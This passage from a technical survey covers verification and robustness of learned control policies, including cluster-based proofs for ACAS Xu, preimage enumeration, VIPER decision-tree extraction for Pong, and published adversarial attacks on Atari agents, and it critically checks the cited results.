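A query can fail even though the network never chooses the label being tested. Suppose a cluster of navigation states has the label "left", and at one state in the region the scores are 1 for left, 1.5 for forward and 2 for right. Forward outscores left, so the verifier reports a counterexample for "forward", but the robot turns right. A query meant only to exclude "forward" should require forward to outscore both turns. The distinction doesn't matter for full robustness, because the action has changed either way.

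For ACAS Xu, the team clusters in the L₂ norm, which Reluplex cannot encode, and then verifies an L₁ ball with the same centre and radius. The preprint justifies this by stating that L₁ distance is never larger than L₂ distance, but in fact it is never smaller. For example, a move of 3 in one input and 4 in another has an L₂ length of 5 and an L₁ length of 7. The conclusion is still correct because the L₁ ball lies inside the L₂ ball, so any counterexample found there belongs to the original region.

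However, the team acknowledges that a proof applies only to the L₁ ball. In five dimensions, that ball has 5% of the L₂ ball's volume. A box with half-width r/√5 also fits inside the L₂ ball, is just as easy to encode, and fills 11% of it.

### The ACAS Xu run

The team applied the method to one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 2,662,704 labelled states. According to Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, domain experts listed important values for each of the five inputs, and the team took every combination. (The total equals 41 × 41 × 1,584, which is consistent with 41 values, 9 degrees apart, for each of the two angles.) The team then ran the network on these states and used its advisories as the labels. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the advisories "were verified", but they do not explain how.

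The network necessarily agrees with its own labels at the grid states, so the experiment tests whether it is consistent between those states. The experiment would not detect a wrong advisory that nobody noticed in the labels.

Clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one state, averaging 375 states each, and 146 clusters with a single state. The team ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster. Reluplex proved 18 clusters safe against every wrong advisory. In 9 others it excluded some wrong advisories and ran out of time on the rest, and in 3 it ran out of time on all of them. It found counterexamples in 6. These results cover 36 clusters, and the preprint does not account for the other four, so the share proved completely safe is between 45% and 55%.

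Păsăreanu and colleagues report larger figures, with 125 regions proved safe against every wrong advisory and 52 against particular ones. They don't give the number of regions tried, so the success rate is unknown. These totals also don't explain the four missing clusters.

The network's developers gave the team a rule for judging the six clusters with counterexamples. A counterexample should have the same relative heading and the same two speeds as nearby states that the network classifies correctly, with only the distance and direction to the intruder differing. The team therefore repeated the search on two slices through each cluster, one with those three inputs fixed at the centre's values and one with them fixed at the combination that occurs most often in the cluster. On the second slice they reduced the radius to stay inside the ball. (If the ball has radius 0.1 and the slice passes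 0.06 from its centre, the radius on the slice is 0.08.)

In two of the six clusters, neither slice contained a counterexample. The other four had counterexamples that met the rule. In two that the preprint illustrates, the network advises a strong left turn where the label is a strong right, and in another it advises a strong right turn instead of "clear of conflict". The experts agreed that the counterexamples were valid, but regarded them as small-range or border cases not important enough to worry about. That is a judgment about consequences, which robustness queries don't measure. The two clusters whose slices had no counterexamples aren't safe either, because their original counterexamples still exist. The team also searched only two of the possible combinations of heading and speeds.

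The method proved much less with images. Of the 7,553 clusters formed from 60,000 handwritten digits, 3,029 contained a single image. Reluplex checked the ten densest clusters and found counterexamples for every wrong label in eight of them, and for all but one wrong label in the other two. Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to which digit an image shows, and small changes to 784 inputs can add up.

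### Does every state in a region deserve the same action?

*DeepSafe* assumes that every state in a region has the same correct label as the cluster. If this is false somewhere in a region, a counterexample may be correct behaviour and a proof may certify a mistake. *DeepSafe* lists both possibilities as threats to the method's validity.

The hypothesis can be false even on the labelled data. Suppose a fine grid of states fills a unit cube in five dimensions, and the correct action is "left" when the first input is below 0.5 and "right" when it is above. K-means with two clusters can settle on a split at exactly 0.5. Each cluster then has one label, so the algorithm stops. The centre of the "left" cluster is 0.25 from the boundary, but the average distance of its states from that centre is about 0.58, because they are spread widely in the other four inputs. The region therefore extends well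 into the other half and contains grid states labelled "right", so even a perfect policy would fail the check.

The ACAS Xu clusters are much smaller than half the space, but the same thing can happen to any cluster that is wide in the directions parallel to a boundary. Shrinking the radius to the average makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A simple precaution is to check each region for known states with a different label before running the verifier.

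In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues build this precaution into the regions. They studied a prototype of ACAS sXu, a version for smaller drones. Their labels come from the lookup table, so they compare the network with the expert itself. Their algorithm groups adjacent table states that have the same advisory, then grows boxes inside each group. A state may join a box only if the enlarged box contains no state from outside the group. As a result, the boundaries where the advisory should change mostly fall in the gaps between boxes.

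Verification can also report the proportion of a box that is proved, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. If the verifier finds a counterexample in a box, the program divides the box and checks the pieces, repeating this until each remaining piece is either proved or very small. *Verification of DNN for sUAS CA* (Irfan, 2020) gives results for a random sample of 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total. The median proved share was 99.66% and the mean was 97.68%, and 41 of the 45 networks tested had a share above 95%.

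Those percentages are shares of the volume of the boxes, not of the whole state space. The gaps between boxes don't count, even though they are where a network and its table are most likely to disagree. The networks as a group match the table in 94.4% of its states, a lower figure than the mean proved share, which would make sense if many of the disagreements are near boundaries. (The gaps also include some areas that are nowhere near a boundary, and Irfan and colleagues left recovering these to future work.)

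Even when the table is exact, a convention determines the label of any state that falls between table states. The sXu system gives such a state the advisory of the nearest table state, so the boundaries between the expert's decisions are jagged where the network's are smooth. A human expert's log has no such rule, so the hypothesis remains an assumption that someone familiar with the task has to defend.

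### How much of the state space do the proofs cover?

Suppose that we rescale each of the five ACAS Xu inputs to run from 0 to 1, so that the state space is a unit cube, and prove robustness with an L∞ radius of 0.01 at every one of the 2,662,704 labelled states. Each ball is a box with sides of length 0.02 and volume 0.02⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. Together they fill at most

2,662,704 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0085,

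or 0.85% of the cube. (They fill less if some overlap or stick out of the cube.) In the five-state experiment, Reluplex needed an average of 15 seconds per proof at radius 0.01. At that rate, one machine would take about 15 months to cover less than a hundredth of the space for one of the 45 networks.

To fill the whole cube, that many boxes would need a radius of at least 0.026, even if they fitted together perfectly. Faster verifiers and more machines could handle the extra work, but finitely many robust balls can completely cover a connected state space only if the policy chooses the same action everywhere. The reason is much the same as the one that rules out global robustness. Adding finitely many more balls can narrow the unproved gap at a decision boundary but not close it.

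Regions built from clusters cover more volume per proof. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe one region in which the network always outputs "clear of conflict", an L₁ ball of radius 0.28 in rescaled inputs. Assuming the same scale as above, its volume is (2 × 0.28)⁵/120, or about 0.046% of the cube, which equals the volume of about 143,000 of the small boxes. From its centre, one angle alone could change by about 100 degrees, or all five inputs could change by 5.6% of their ranges at once, without leaving the region. Even if all 125 fully proved regions were this large and none overlapped, they would fill less than 6% of the cube.

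These percentages can mislead, because a controller doesn't visit all states equally often. Suppose every run of some system stays within a thin tube through the five-dimensional cube, one unit long and 0.02 wide in each of the other four directions. Fifty boxes of radius 0.01, placed end to end, cover the tube. They fill only 0.000016% of the cube but include every state the policy encounters. A proof covering 99.9% of the cube could still miss the tube entirely.

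We would like to know the probability that the system is in a proved region while it operates. Estimating this requires data from operation, and the probability changes with the policy because different actions lead to different states. A log of an expert's runs shows where the expert went, which may not be where the learned policy goes. The ACAS Xu grid is even less useful for this estimate, because it contains every combination of the chosen values regardless of how often aircraft encounter each one.

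Coverage of visited states also determines whether *run-time guards* are practical. Both Păsăreanu and colleagues and Grese and Pasareanu suggest storing the proved regions on board and checking whether the current state is in one of them. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' version, the system takes a fail-safe action whenever it is not. This fallback will rarely be needed if the regions contain most of the states that occur in flight, but if they contain only 6%, it will control the aircraft almost all the time and the proofs about the network will have little practical effect.

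### Mapping the unsafe states instead

*Enumeration* avoids choosing balls or clusters by starting from the actions. It takes a large region and a rule for which actions are unsafe there, then searches for all the states in the region where the policy chooses an unsafe action. This set is called the *preimage* of the unsafe outputs.

The two-input network from the previous section is small enough to analyse by hand. Its margin is m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, and we call a state unsafe if m ≤ 0. In the L∞ ball of radius 1 around (1, 1), both inputs run from 0 to 2. When x₁ ≤ x₂, the unit h₂ is inactive, and the unsafe states are those with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, which form a small triangle. When x₁ > x₂, the unsafe states are those with x₂ ≤ 0.25, which form a strip along the bottom. Together they cover 13.3% of the ball. An ordinary verifier would return a single counterexample, such as (0.2, 0.2), which isn't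 enough to tell that nearly all the unsafe states have low values of x₂.

A larger ReLU network works the same way, except that the number of pieces can grow exponentially. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues study the reverse problem, listing all the safe regions, and note that it is #P-hard. #P problems involve counting solutions, which researchers generally believe is harder than deciding whether one exists, as in NP problems. In practice, exact methods often produce so many fragments that they run out of memory.

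Approximate methods produce only part of the map. PREMAP uses linear bounds and branch and bound, like the verifiers described earlier. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use sampling, which is faster, but the areas they mark as unsafe may include some safe states. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare the three methods on VCAS (a vertical collision-avoidance policy), two small control tasks, and a task called Dubin's rejoin. Coverage is the share of the unsafe set that a method finds.

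| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Pole balancing | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| Pole balancing | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 |
| Pole balancing | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar landing | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
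| Lunar landing | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| Lunar landing | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, giving up about 9% of the unsafe set reduces the time from an hour and three quarters to 13 seconds with PREMAP, and to less than a second with sampling. The advantage of sampling varies by task. RF-ProVe is ten times faster than PREMAP on Dubin's rejoin and finds more of the unsafe set, but on lunar landing it saves less than a third of the time.

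A map with 75% of the unsafe states is very useful for debugging, since it shows an engineer where to collect more data or retrain. It would make a bad run-time guard, because the guard would treat up to a quarter of the unsafe states as safe. A guard needs an approximation that contains every unsafe state, even if it also contains some safe ones. INVPROP, another tool in the survey, computes such outer bounds, but Marzari and colleagues say its scalability for large policies is limited.

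Unlike clustering, enumeration also needs a rule for which actions are unsafe in which states. This rule is easy to write for an obstacle directly ahead, but when a policy copies a human expert, the log may be the only description of the right action. Engineers must then again decide how far from each recorded state its action should still apply.

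## A Pong policy copied from an expert and checked exactly

If the expert is a program, engineers can run it on any state and use its answers to train any kind of policy. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a *decision tree* to copy an expert neural network that plays the video game Pong. The maximum safe radius is hard to compute for a neural network, but for their tree it takes a few thousand subtractions.

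A decision tree compares one feature of the state with a threshold to choose between two branches, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which holds an action. Each comparison limits a single feature, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box. The tree has one box per leaf, while a ReLU network can divide the states into exponentially many pieces.

### Copying the expert

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The reward is 1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost, so a game to 21 points ends with a total between −21 and 21. The expert is a *deep Q-network*, which uses screen images to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards. The expert takes the action with the highest Q, and V(s) is that highest value.

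Fitting a tree to recordings of the expert's games can go wrong, because the tree makes a few mistakes and reaches states that never came up in those games. DAGGER, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, deals with this by letting the learner play while the expert supplies the labels. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, adds a weighting:

1. The expert plays ten games, and the program records every state with the expert's action.
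2. The program draws a sample from the records, choosing each state with probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the difference between the best action's value and the worst's. It fits a tree to the sample.
3. The new tree plays ten games. The program labels the states it visits with the actions the expert would have taken there, and adds them to the records.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are 80 trees, and VIPER returns the best one.

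The weight is close to zero when the ball is flying away from the paddle, because almost any move will do, and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle, because the wrong move loses the point. The tree therefore gets most of its training data from states where the choice of move matters.

Some experts output a probability for each action instead of a Q-value, and VIPER then uses the logarithm of the probability as Q. The weight then measures how much more likely the expert is to choose its most probable action than its least probable one. This may be a poor substitute for a weight based on Q-values, since an expert can strongly favour one action in a state where the choice doesn't affect the reward.

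### Fewer mistakes, worse play

Bastani and colleagues motivate the weighting with a small decision problem. In a version with concrete numbers, the states lie in a row from −9 on the left to 9 on the right, and a run starts at 0 and lasts at most 30 steps. A goal below state −8 is worth 30, state 9 is worth 29.5, and state −9 is worth nothing. Reaching any of these three ends the run. The expert walks left to −8, steps down and earns 30.

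Training that counts disagreements with the expert would choose the policy "always left" over "always right", even though "always right" earns more. "Always left" agrees with the expert on nine of its ten decisions, but at −8 it moves past the goal and earns nothing. "Always right" disagrees with the expert on nine of its ten decisions and earns 29.5.

The value gap, V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), ranks the two policies correctly. Eight of the nine mistakes by "always right" have a gap of zero, because the expert could still turn round and reach the goal in time, and the ninth has a gap of 0.5. The single mistake by "always left" has a gap of 30. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these gaps over the states a policy visits equals the reward it loses relative to the expert.

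VIPER chooses its weights before the tree exists, so it uses the value gap for the worst action rather than for the action the tree will take. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10, although choosing the second instead of the first loses only 0.1. In the small problem, Bastani and colleagues specify that an impossible action, such as "down" anywhere except at −8, ends the run with no reward. The worst action therefore loses all 30 at every state from −8 to 8, so these states all get the same weight and the weighted count still favours "always left". It favours "always right" only if we leave out the impossible actions. The example therefore supports the value gap more strongly than it supports the weights VIPER uses.

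For a run of T steps, the published bound for DAGGER can grow with T² when one mistake can lose all later reward, while the bound for the weighted version of DAGGER grows with T if the learner is accurate in critical states. Both bounds require a convex training objective, which decision trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic.

The experimental evidence is better. To reach a perfect score of 21 in Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes and unweighted DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the trees had 127 and 3,459 nodes. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's focus on critical states probably explains the difference. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) wanted a closer study of how much tree size depends on the weighting.

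### The distance to the nearest other leaf

A tree's action changes only when the state moves into a leaf with a different action. Each leaf is a box, so the L∞ distance to it is easy to compute. It is the largest amount by which any feature of the state lies outside the leaf's range for that feature, or zero if every feature lies inside. The maximum safe radius is the smallest distance to any leaf with a different action.

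Take a tree with two features, position x and speed v:

- If v is at most 0.2, the action is "stay".
- Otherwise, if x is at most 6, the action is "down".
- Otherwise, the action is "up".

At x = 4 and v = 1, the action is "down". To reach the "stay" leaf, v has to fall by 0.8. To reach the "up" leaf, x has to rise by 2, and v need not change. The radius is the smaller of the two distances, 0.8.

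At x = 4 and v = 0.1, the action is "stay". Reaching "down" takes a change of just over 0.1 in v. Reaching "up" takes the same change in v and a change of 2 in x, but the L∞ distance counts only the larger change, so it is 2. (In the L₁ norm it would be 2.1.) The radius is the distance to "down", 0.1.

Bastani and colleagues compute the distance to each leaf with a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The distance is the minimum ε such that the leaf contains a state within ε of s₀. Their printed formula maximises ε instead, which has no finite answer because any larger ε also satisfies the constraints, but the surrounding text makes clear that they want the minimum. *Robustness Verification for Knowledge-Based Logic of Risky Driving Scenes* (2023) gives the formula correctly, as a minimum over the leaves with another label.

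A linear program isn't necessary. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes a direct method whose running time is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features, for any of the usual norms. A tree also avoids most of the rounding problems that networks have, because it compares stored numbers with thresholds and never adds up long sums. The program on the device can therefore make exactly the comparisons assumed in the proof.

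A policy that takes a vote among many trees lacks this convenience, because each combination of leaves, one from every tree, may define a separate piece of the state space. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) notes that finding the exact radius for such an ensemble is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

### Five states in Atari Pong

The tree's input is a list of numbers that a program extracts from the screen images: the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the paddle. (Bastani and colleagues call this a seven-dimensional state, but it adds up to eight numbers.) The 769-node tree scored a perfect 21, the same as its expert averaged over 50 games.

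Bastani and colleagues computed the tree's radius at five random states. The radii ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took just under 2.9 seconds to compute. For the larger DAGGER tree, the computation took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

For comparison, they ran Reluplex on a neural network at the same five states. They couldn't use the expert, which takes images, so they trained another network on the extracted features. Four runs per state were enough to locate the network's radius to within 0.1. This took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of the states. At the fifth, Reluplex had not finished after an hour.

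The tree is much faster to check, but the times are little evidence of which policy is more robust, because Bastani and colleagues don't report the network's radii. The comparison also dates from 2018, and current verifiers are considerably faster than Reluplex was. A tree would still have the advantage of a predictable checking time, because the program visits every leaf once, whatever the state.

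What a radius of 0.5 means in the game is less clear. One number covers positions, velocities, accelerations and jerk, so the problem of mixed units returns. According to Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues, in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, the extracted features are whole numbers. If so, a ball of radius 0.5 around a state from the game contains no other state that the game can produce, and the proof there is true but empty. (The figure of 2.8 is odd in that case. Tree training normally puts thresholds halfway between observed values, which would make every radius at a whole-number state a multiple of 0.5. The random states may not have been whole numbers.)

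Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong moves from one state to the next, and they chose robustness mainly because they could check it without one. They didn't say whether any of the five states was critical, so the experiment doesn't connect the radii to the weights that shaped the tree.

### A proof about the copy

The radii apply only to the tree. They are neither upper nor lower bounds on the expert network's radii, even where the two policies choose the same action, because the network may change its action much closer to the state or much further away.

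Two policies can get the same score and still make different decisions. In *MoËT*, Vasić, Petrović and colleagues (2022) copied the same Pong network into mixtures of trees, in which a simple linear rule sets each tree's weight. Their best copy scored 21 but chose the expert's action only about 90% of the time, and VIPER's trees agreed with the expert less often. If the disagreements were independent, a copy with 90% agreement would have only about a 10% chance of matching its expert for 22 decisions in a row, and a game lasts about 1,600 decisions.

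In a lunar landing task, closer agreement with the expert even came with lower reward. The copy with the highest reward scored about 262, compared with the expert's 191, but matched the expert on only 55% of decisions. The copy that matched most often, at 79%, scored 204.

Abdelzad and colleagues argue that agreement averaged over all states is the wrong measure for verification. After the first disagreement, the copy and the expert may be in different states, and a proof about the copy's run no longer describes the expert's. They therefore count the steps before the first disagreement. On pole balancing, VIPER's trees disagreed with the expert more often in the early steps than trees trained on plain recordings of the expert, which is a drawback for proofs that cover only the first few steps.

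Their own method trains only on the part of each expert run up to the first disagreement, plus one step. On Pong, the resulting trees agreed with the expert for longer and longer through all 40 rounds of training, while trees trained on longer stretches of play soon began to diverge from the expert near the start of a run. Some disagreement is unavoidable because different screen images can produce the same extracted features. If the expert acts differently on those images, no tree given only the features can match it.

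In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used simulations to test whether results verified on a copy also hold for the original networks. They copied the networks that control a team of drones into decision trees that agreed with them on 97.9% of decisions. For the trees, a model checker, a program that computes the probability of events in a formal model, calculated a 0.3% chance of collision, below the permitted 1%. Simulations of the original networks gave results for the safety properties that differed from the model checker's by less than 0.6 percentage points.

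That is decent evidence about the networks, but it is statistical, and the simulations could have provided it without the trees. The figure for the trees isn't a strict bound either, because the model relies on estimates of the other drones' behavior from sample runs. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points. That alone exceeds the 1% threshold, although they write that the total would stay well below it.

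The clean solution, which Bastani and colleagues intend, is to deploy the tree instead of the network, so that the proof applies to the policy that makes the decisions. In Pong, this loses no score. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it lost about 4% of the reward (4,014 against 4,189), and the tree had 9,757 nodes.

### A perfect score and a missed ball

Bastani and colleagues also built a toy version of Pong with known rules so that they could prove properties of whole games. The ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. A wall replaces the opponent. The state consists of five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position.

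They trained a network to play this game and used VIPER to copy it into a tree with 31 nodes. The tree got the maximum reward of 250 in its tests. The network's perfect average came from 50 runs, which is weak evidence of safety, since a policy that fails in 5% of runs would succeed in all 50 about 8% of the time.

The goal was to prove that the paddle never misses the ball. This follows if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed time, because the argument then repeats forever. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so 40 steps are enough. Within each leaf of the tree and each case of the bouncing rules, the next state is a linear function of the current one. The claim can therefore be written as a long formula of linear conditions, and the solver Z3 can search for a run that violates it.

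Z3 found one in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle swings back and forth and can fail to return it. The original network handled this start correctly, though Bastani and colleagues point out that it may have undiscovered failures of its own.

They then repaired the system in two alternative ways. The first was to add a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in a region where the tree had been taking a clearly bad one. The second was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either repair, the solver proved that the paddle never misses, and every check took less than five seconds. One of the NeurIPS reviewers had asked why lengthening the paddle was preferable to changing the policy. The question is fair because an engineer can rarely make the physical task easier to suit the controller, but the repaired tree shows that changing the policy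 also works.

Another reviewer noticed an error in the formula for the game's rules. For each region of the state space, the formula has a condition that says what the next state must be if the current state is in that region, and it joins these conditions with "or". Every state is outside some region, and that region's condition is then true whatever the next state is, so the formula permits any sequence of states. The published paper still contains the error. The proofs can't have used this version, because the solver would have reported a false counterexample every time. The code presumably joined the conditions with "and".

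Pointwise robustness would not have shown whether the paddle misses the ball. An oscillating paddle keeps crossing a boundary between leaves of the decision tree with different actions. Any useful tree must have some states near such a boundary, and the robustness radius there is small whether or not the crossing ends in a miss.

Nearly maximal rewards can hide failures in pole balancing too. Using a linear approximation of the physics, Bastani and colleagues proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained VIPER trees for a version of this task and selected three with nearly maximal reward. All three passed the ten-step check, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps. For one of them, sampling 100 million starting states found 12 that led to actual failures. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance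 of including such a state.

Bastani and colleagues left automatic repair to future work, and König and colleagues offer one method. When their verifier finds a possible failure, or counterexample, it traces the run back several steps, and half of the later training episodes start from those earlier states. They tested this on trees trained directly for the task instead of copied from a network. For pole balancing, it raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 for the same procedure without the counterexamples. The verifier ran out of memory before it could prove 200 steps for any tree, and the average reward fell from 496 to 423. On a task where a car must swing itself out of a valley, 53 of 60 training runs produced a tree that provably succeeds from every permitted start, compared with 46 without the counterexamples.

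### Regions of unchanged action

A small radius can be harmless. For pole balancing, one of Vasić and colleagues' policies consists of a single rule: push right if

2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1,

and left otherwise, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. With the cart in the centre and everything still, all four are zero and the policy pushes right. The L∞ radius there is 1 divided by the sum of the coefficients, or about 0.018. Yet the situation is symmetrical, so a push to the left would be just as good.

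The radius also does not describe the shape of the region in which the action stays the same. In the two-feature tree, the "down" region around x = 4 and v = 1 extends to every higher speed, but the radius is only 0.8 because the nearest boundary is on the other side. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes the whole region for policies with discrete states. Two states are neighbours if they differ by one unit in one numerical feature, or in the value of one categorical feature. Starting from the given state, the program runs the policy on all neighbours, then on the neighbours of those with the same action, and so on until every state bordering the region has a different action. It also reports which of these bordering states are closest to the start.

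The search uses only the policy's outputs, so it works equally well for a network and a tree, and the result is exact for the policy itself rather than for a copy. But the program has to visit every state in the region. For large state spaces, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops once it has found the nearest states where the policy chooses a different action.

They tested it on deep Q-networks for a taxi game with 500 states, in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. When the taxi is at the passenger's location, the fully trained policy picks the passenger up, and the region contains three states that differ only in the destination. When the taxi is driving south towards a passenger, the region contains 125 states, a quarter of the total. In both cases a single unit of change is enough to alter the action, so the radius is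 the same. Only the region shows that the driving decision is unaffected by most details of the state, while the pickup depends on nearly all of them.

The pickup decision should have a small region, because picking up makes sense only where the passenger is. In the same situation, an untrained network's action was to drive into a wall, and its region had nine states, three times as many. In a second game, where an agent walks across a small room, Elashkin and Grumberg found a "move forward" decision with a region of only two states, which they interpreted as a sign of brittleness. A small region can therefore mean precision or fragility, depending on what the agent ought to do in the neighbouring states, and that can't be determined from the policy's outputs.

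## Atari agents attacked at critical moments

VIPER gives extra weight to states where a wrong move would do serious harm, and an attacker can target the same states. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) compares two moments in a game of Pong. At step 84, a small change to the image makes the agent move its paddle down instead of up, and it misses the ball. At step 25, when the ball is far away, a small change has no effect on the score. A verifier that found a counterexample at both steps would report them as identical failures.

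An *attack* of this kind alters the image that the policy receives but not the game itself. The policy responds to the altered image, but the game continues from the real state, so the right action is still the one for that state, as with sensor error.

### Changes at every step, and at a quarter of them

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained some as deep Q-networks (DQN) and others with TRPO and A3C, two algorithms that train a network to output a probability for each action. Each agent's input was the last four screens, each 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. They altered the input at every step and averaged the score over ten games. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001 often cut the score by half or more.

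A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so rounding to the nearest level would undo it. The attack works only if someone alters the numbers after the program has converted the image. For a policy that reads 8-bit images directly, the L∞ ball of radius 0.001 contains only the original image, which is the same problem as with Pong's whole-number features. The result still shows that these networks change their action extremely close to ordinary game states.

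Scores fell furthest when Huang and colleagues limited the L₁ norm instead, which allows large changes to a few pixels. For ε = 0.001, their L₁ limit was 0.001 times the number of inputs, 28,224, which is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the altered image contained a fake ball below the real one.

Lin and colleagues asked how few steps an attack needs. They defined the agent's *preference* in a state as the probability of its most likely action minus that of its least likely one. For DQN agents, they first converted the Q-values into probabilities. They altered the input only at steps where the preference exceeded a threshold, which they varied. Altering the input at 25% of the steps lowered the score as much, on average, as altering it at every step across Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command.

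This alone doesn't show that timing matters, since a random 25% might have done the same damage. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) provides a better comparison for an A3C agent playing Pong. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 per game, was not very effective. Altering about 120 frames in which the agent's estimate of its future reward was high did far more harm. That estimate is only a rough guide to when a mistake is harmful, because it can be high whatever the agent does next.

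Both 2017 attack studies found DQN agents more vulnerable in most cases, but their results differ on Pong. It is one of the games where Huang and colleagues saw this pattern most clearly, but it is the exception in Lin and colleagues' results. Huang and colleagues tested at most three networks per game and algorithm, so variation between individual networks may explain some of the difference.

### Timing and robust training in recent work

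Researchers have since trained agents to resist small perturbations, and some of these defences come with certificates. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked several such agents with SHIFT, a method that uses an image generator to change what the picture shows, for example by removing a pedestrian from a road. SHIFT chooses when to attack based on the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, the same quantity that VIPER uses to weight its training data.

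The table shows average scores over ten runs, with SHIFT altering either 25% or all of the steps. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN are the robustly trained agents. Freeway is an Atari game about crossing a road, Doom is a shooting game, and AirSim is a driving simulator.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 40.3 |
| Plain DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 19.6 / 1.2 | 55.0 / −354.0 | 20.8 / 9.8 |
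| SA-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 27.6 / 19.4 | 62.2 / −375.0 | 6.7 / 5.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 26.8 / 20.2 | −38.4 / −299.6 | 20.7 / 5.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.0 / −20.8 | 20.8 / 10.2 | 61.4 / −335.0 | 20.7 / 0.9 |

In Pong, altering a quarter of the steps was enough to lose almost every point, and robust training made hardly any difference. In Doom, three of the four agents still scored 55 or more when SHIFT altered a quarter of the steps, then collapsed when it altered all of them. The 25% figure from 2017 is therefore an average over particular games, and some games give an agent more chances to recover than others. (A second version of SHIFT does more damage at 25% in most of these cases, but it shows the agent generated images at the remaining steps too, so it says little about timing.)

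Sun and colleagues argue that earlier tests made the defences look better than they were. Random-looking noise, even at 15 grey levels per pixel, leaves the pedestrians where they are, so an agent that ignores noise passes the test. In Freeway, images from SHIFT's generator were closer to the true images in L₂ distance than images with added noise were. But removing an object changes a few pixels by a large amount, which would put the image outside a small L∞ ball, so a proof of pointwise robustness for that ball would not cover it. The policy is also not clearly at fault, since driving on is the right response to an empty road.

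Other recent attacks take more than the current step into account. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that steers the agent into vulnerable states instead of waiting for them to occur. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) make each perturbation depend on the previous ones and favour those that reduce later reward the most. They report only about a 3% improvement over an earlier attack that also considered future reward.

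### Margin and value gap

The danger of a state depends on how easily the policy's action flips there and how much expected reward the flip loses. The action flips more easily when the network's margin is small or shrinks quickly nearby. The loss is the value gap between the original action and the new one in the real state.

This example assumes that the margin falls by 1 at the worst point in the perturbation ball around each of four Pong states. The value gap is for the action with the second-best score.

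| State | Margin | Value gap | Effect of the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away, scores close | 0.2 | 0.01 | Action flips, costing 0.01 points |
| Ball far away, scores well apart | 3 | 0.01 | No flip, and a flip would hardly matter |
| Ball near the paddle, scores well apart | 3 | 1 | No flip, though a flip would lose the point |
| Ball near the paddle, scores close | 0.2 | 1 | Action flips and the agent loses the point |

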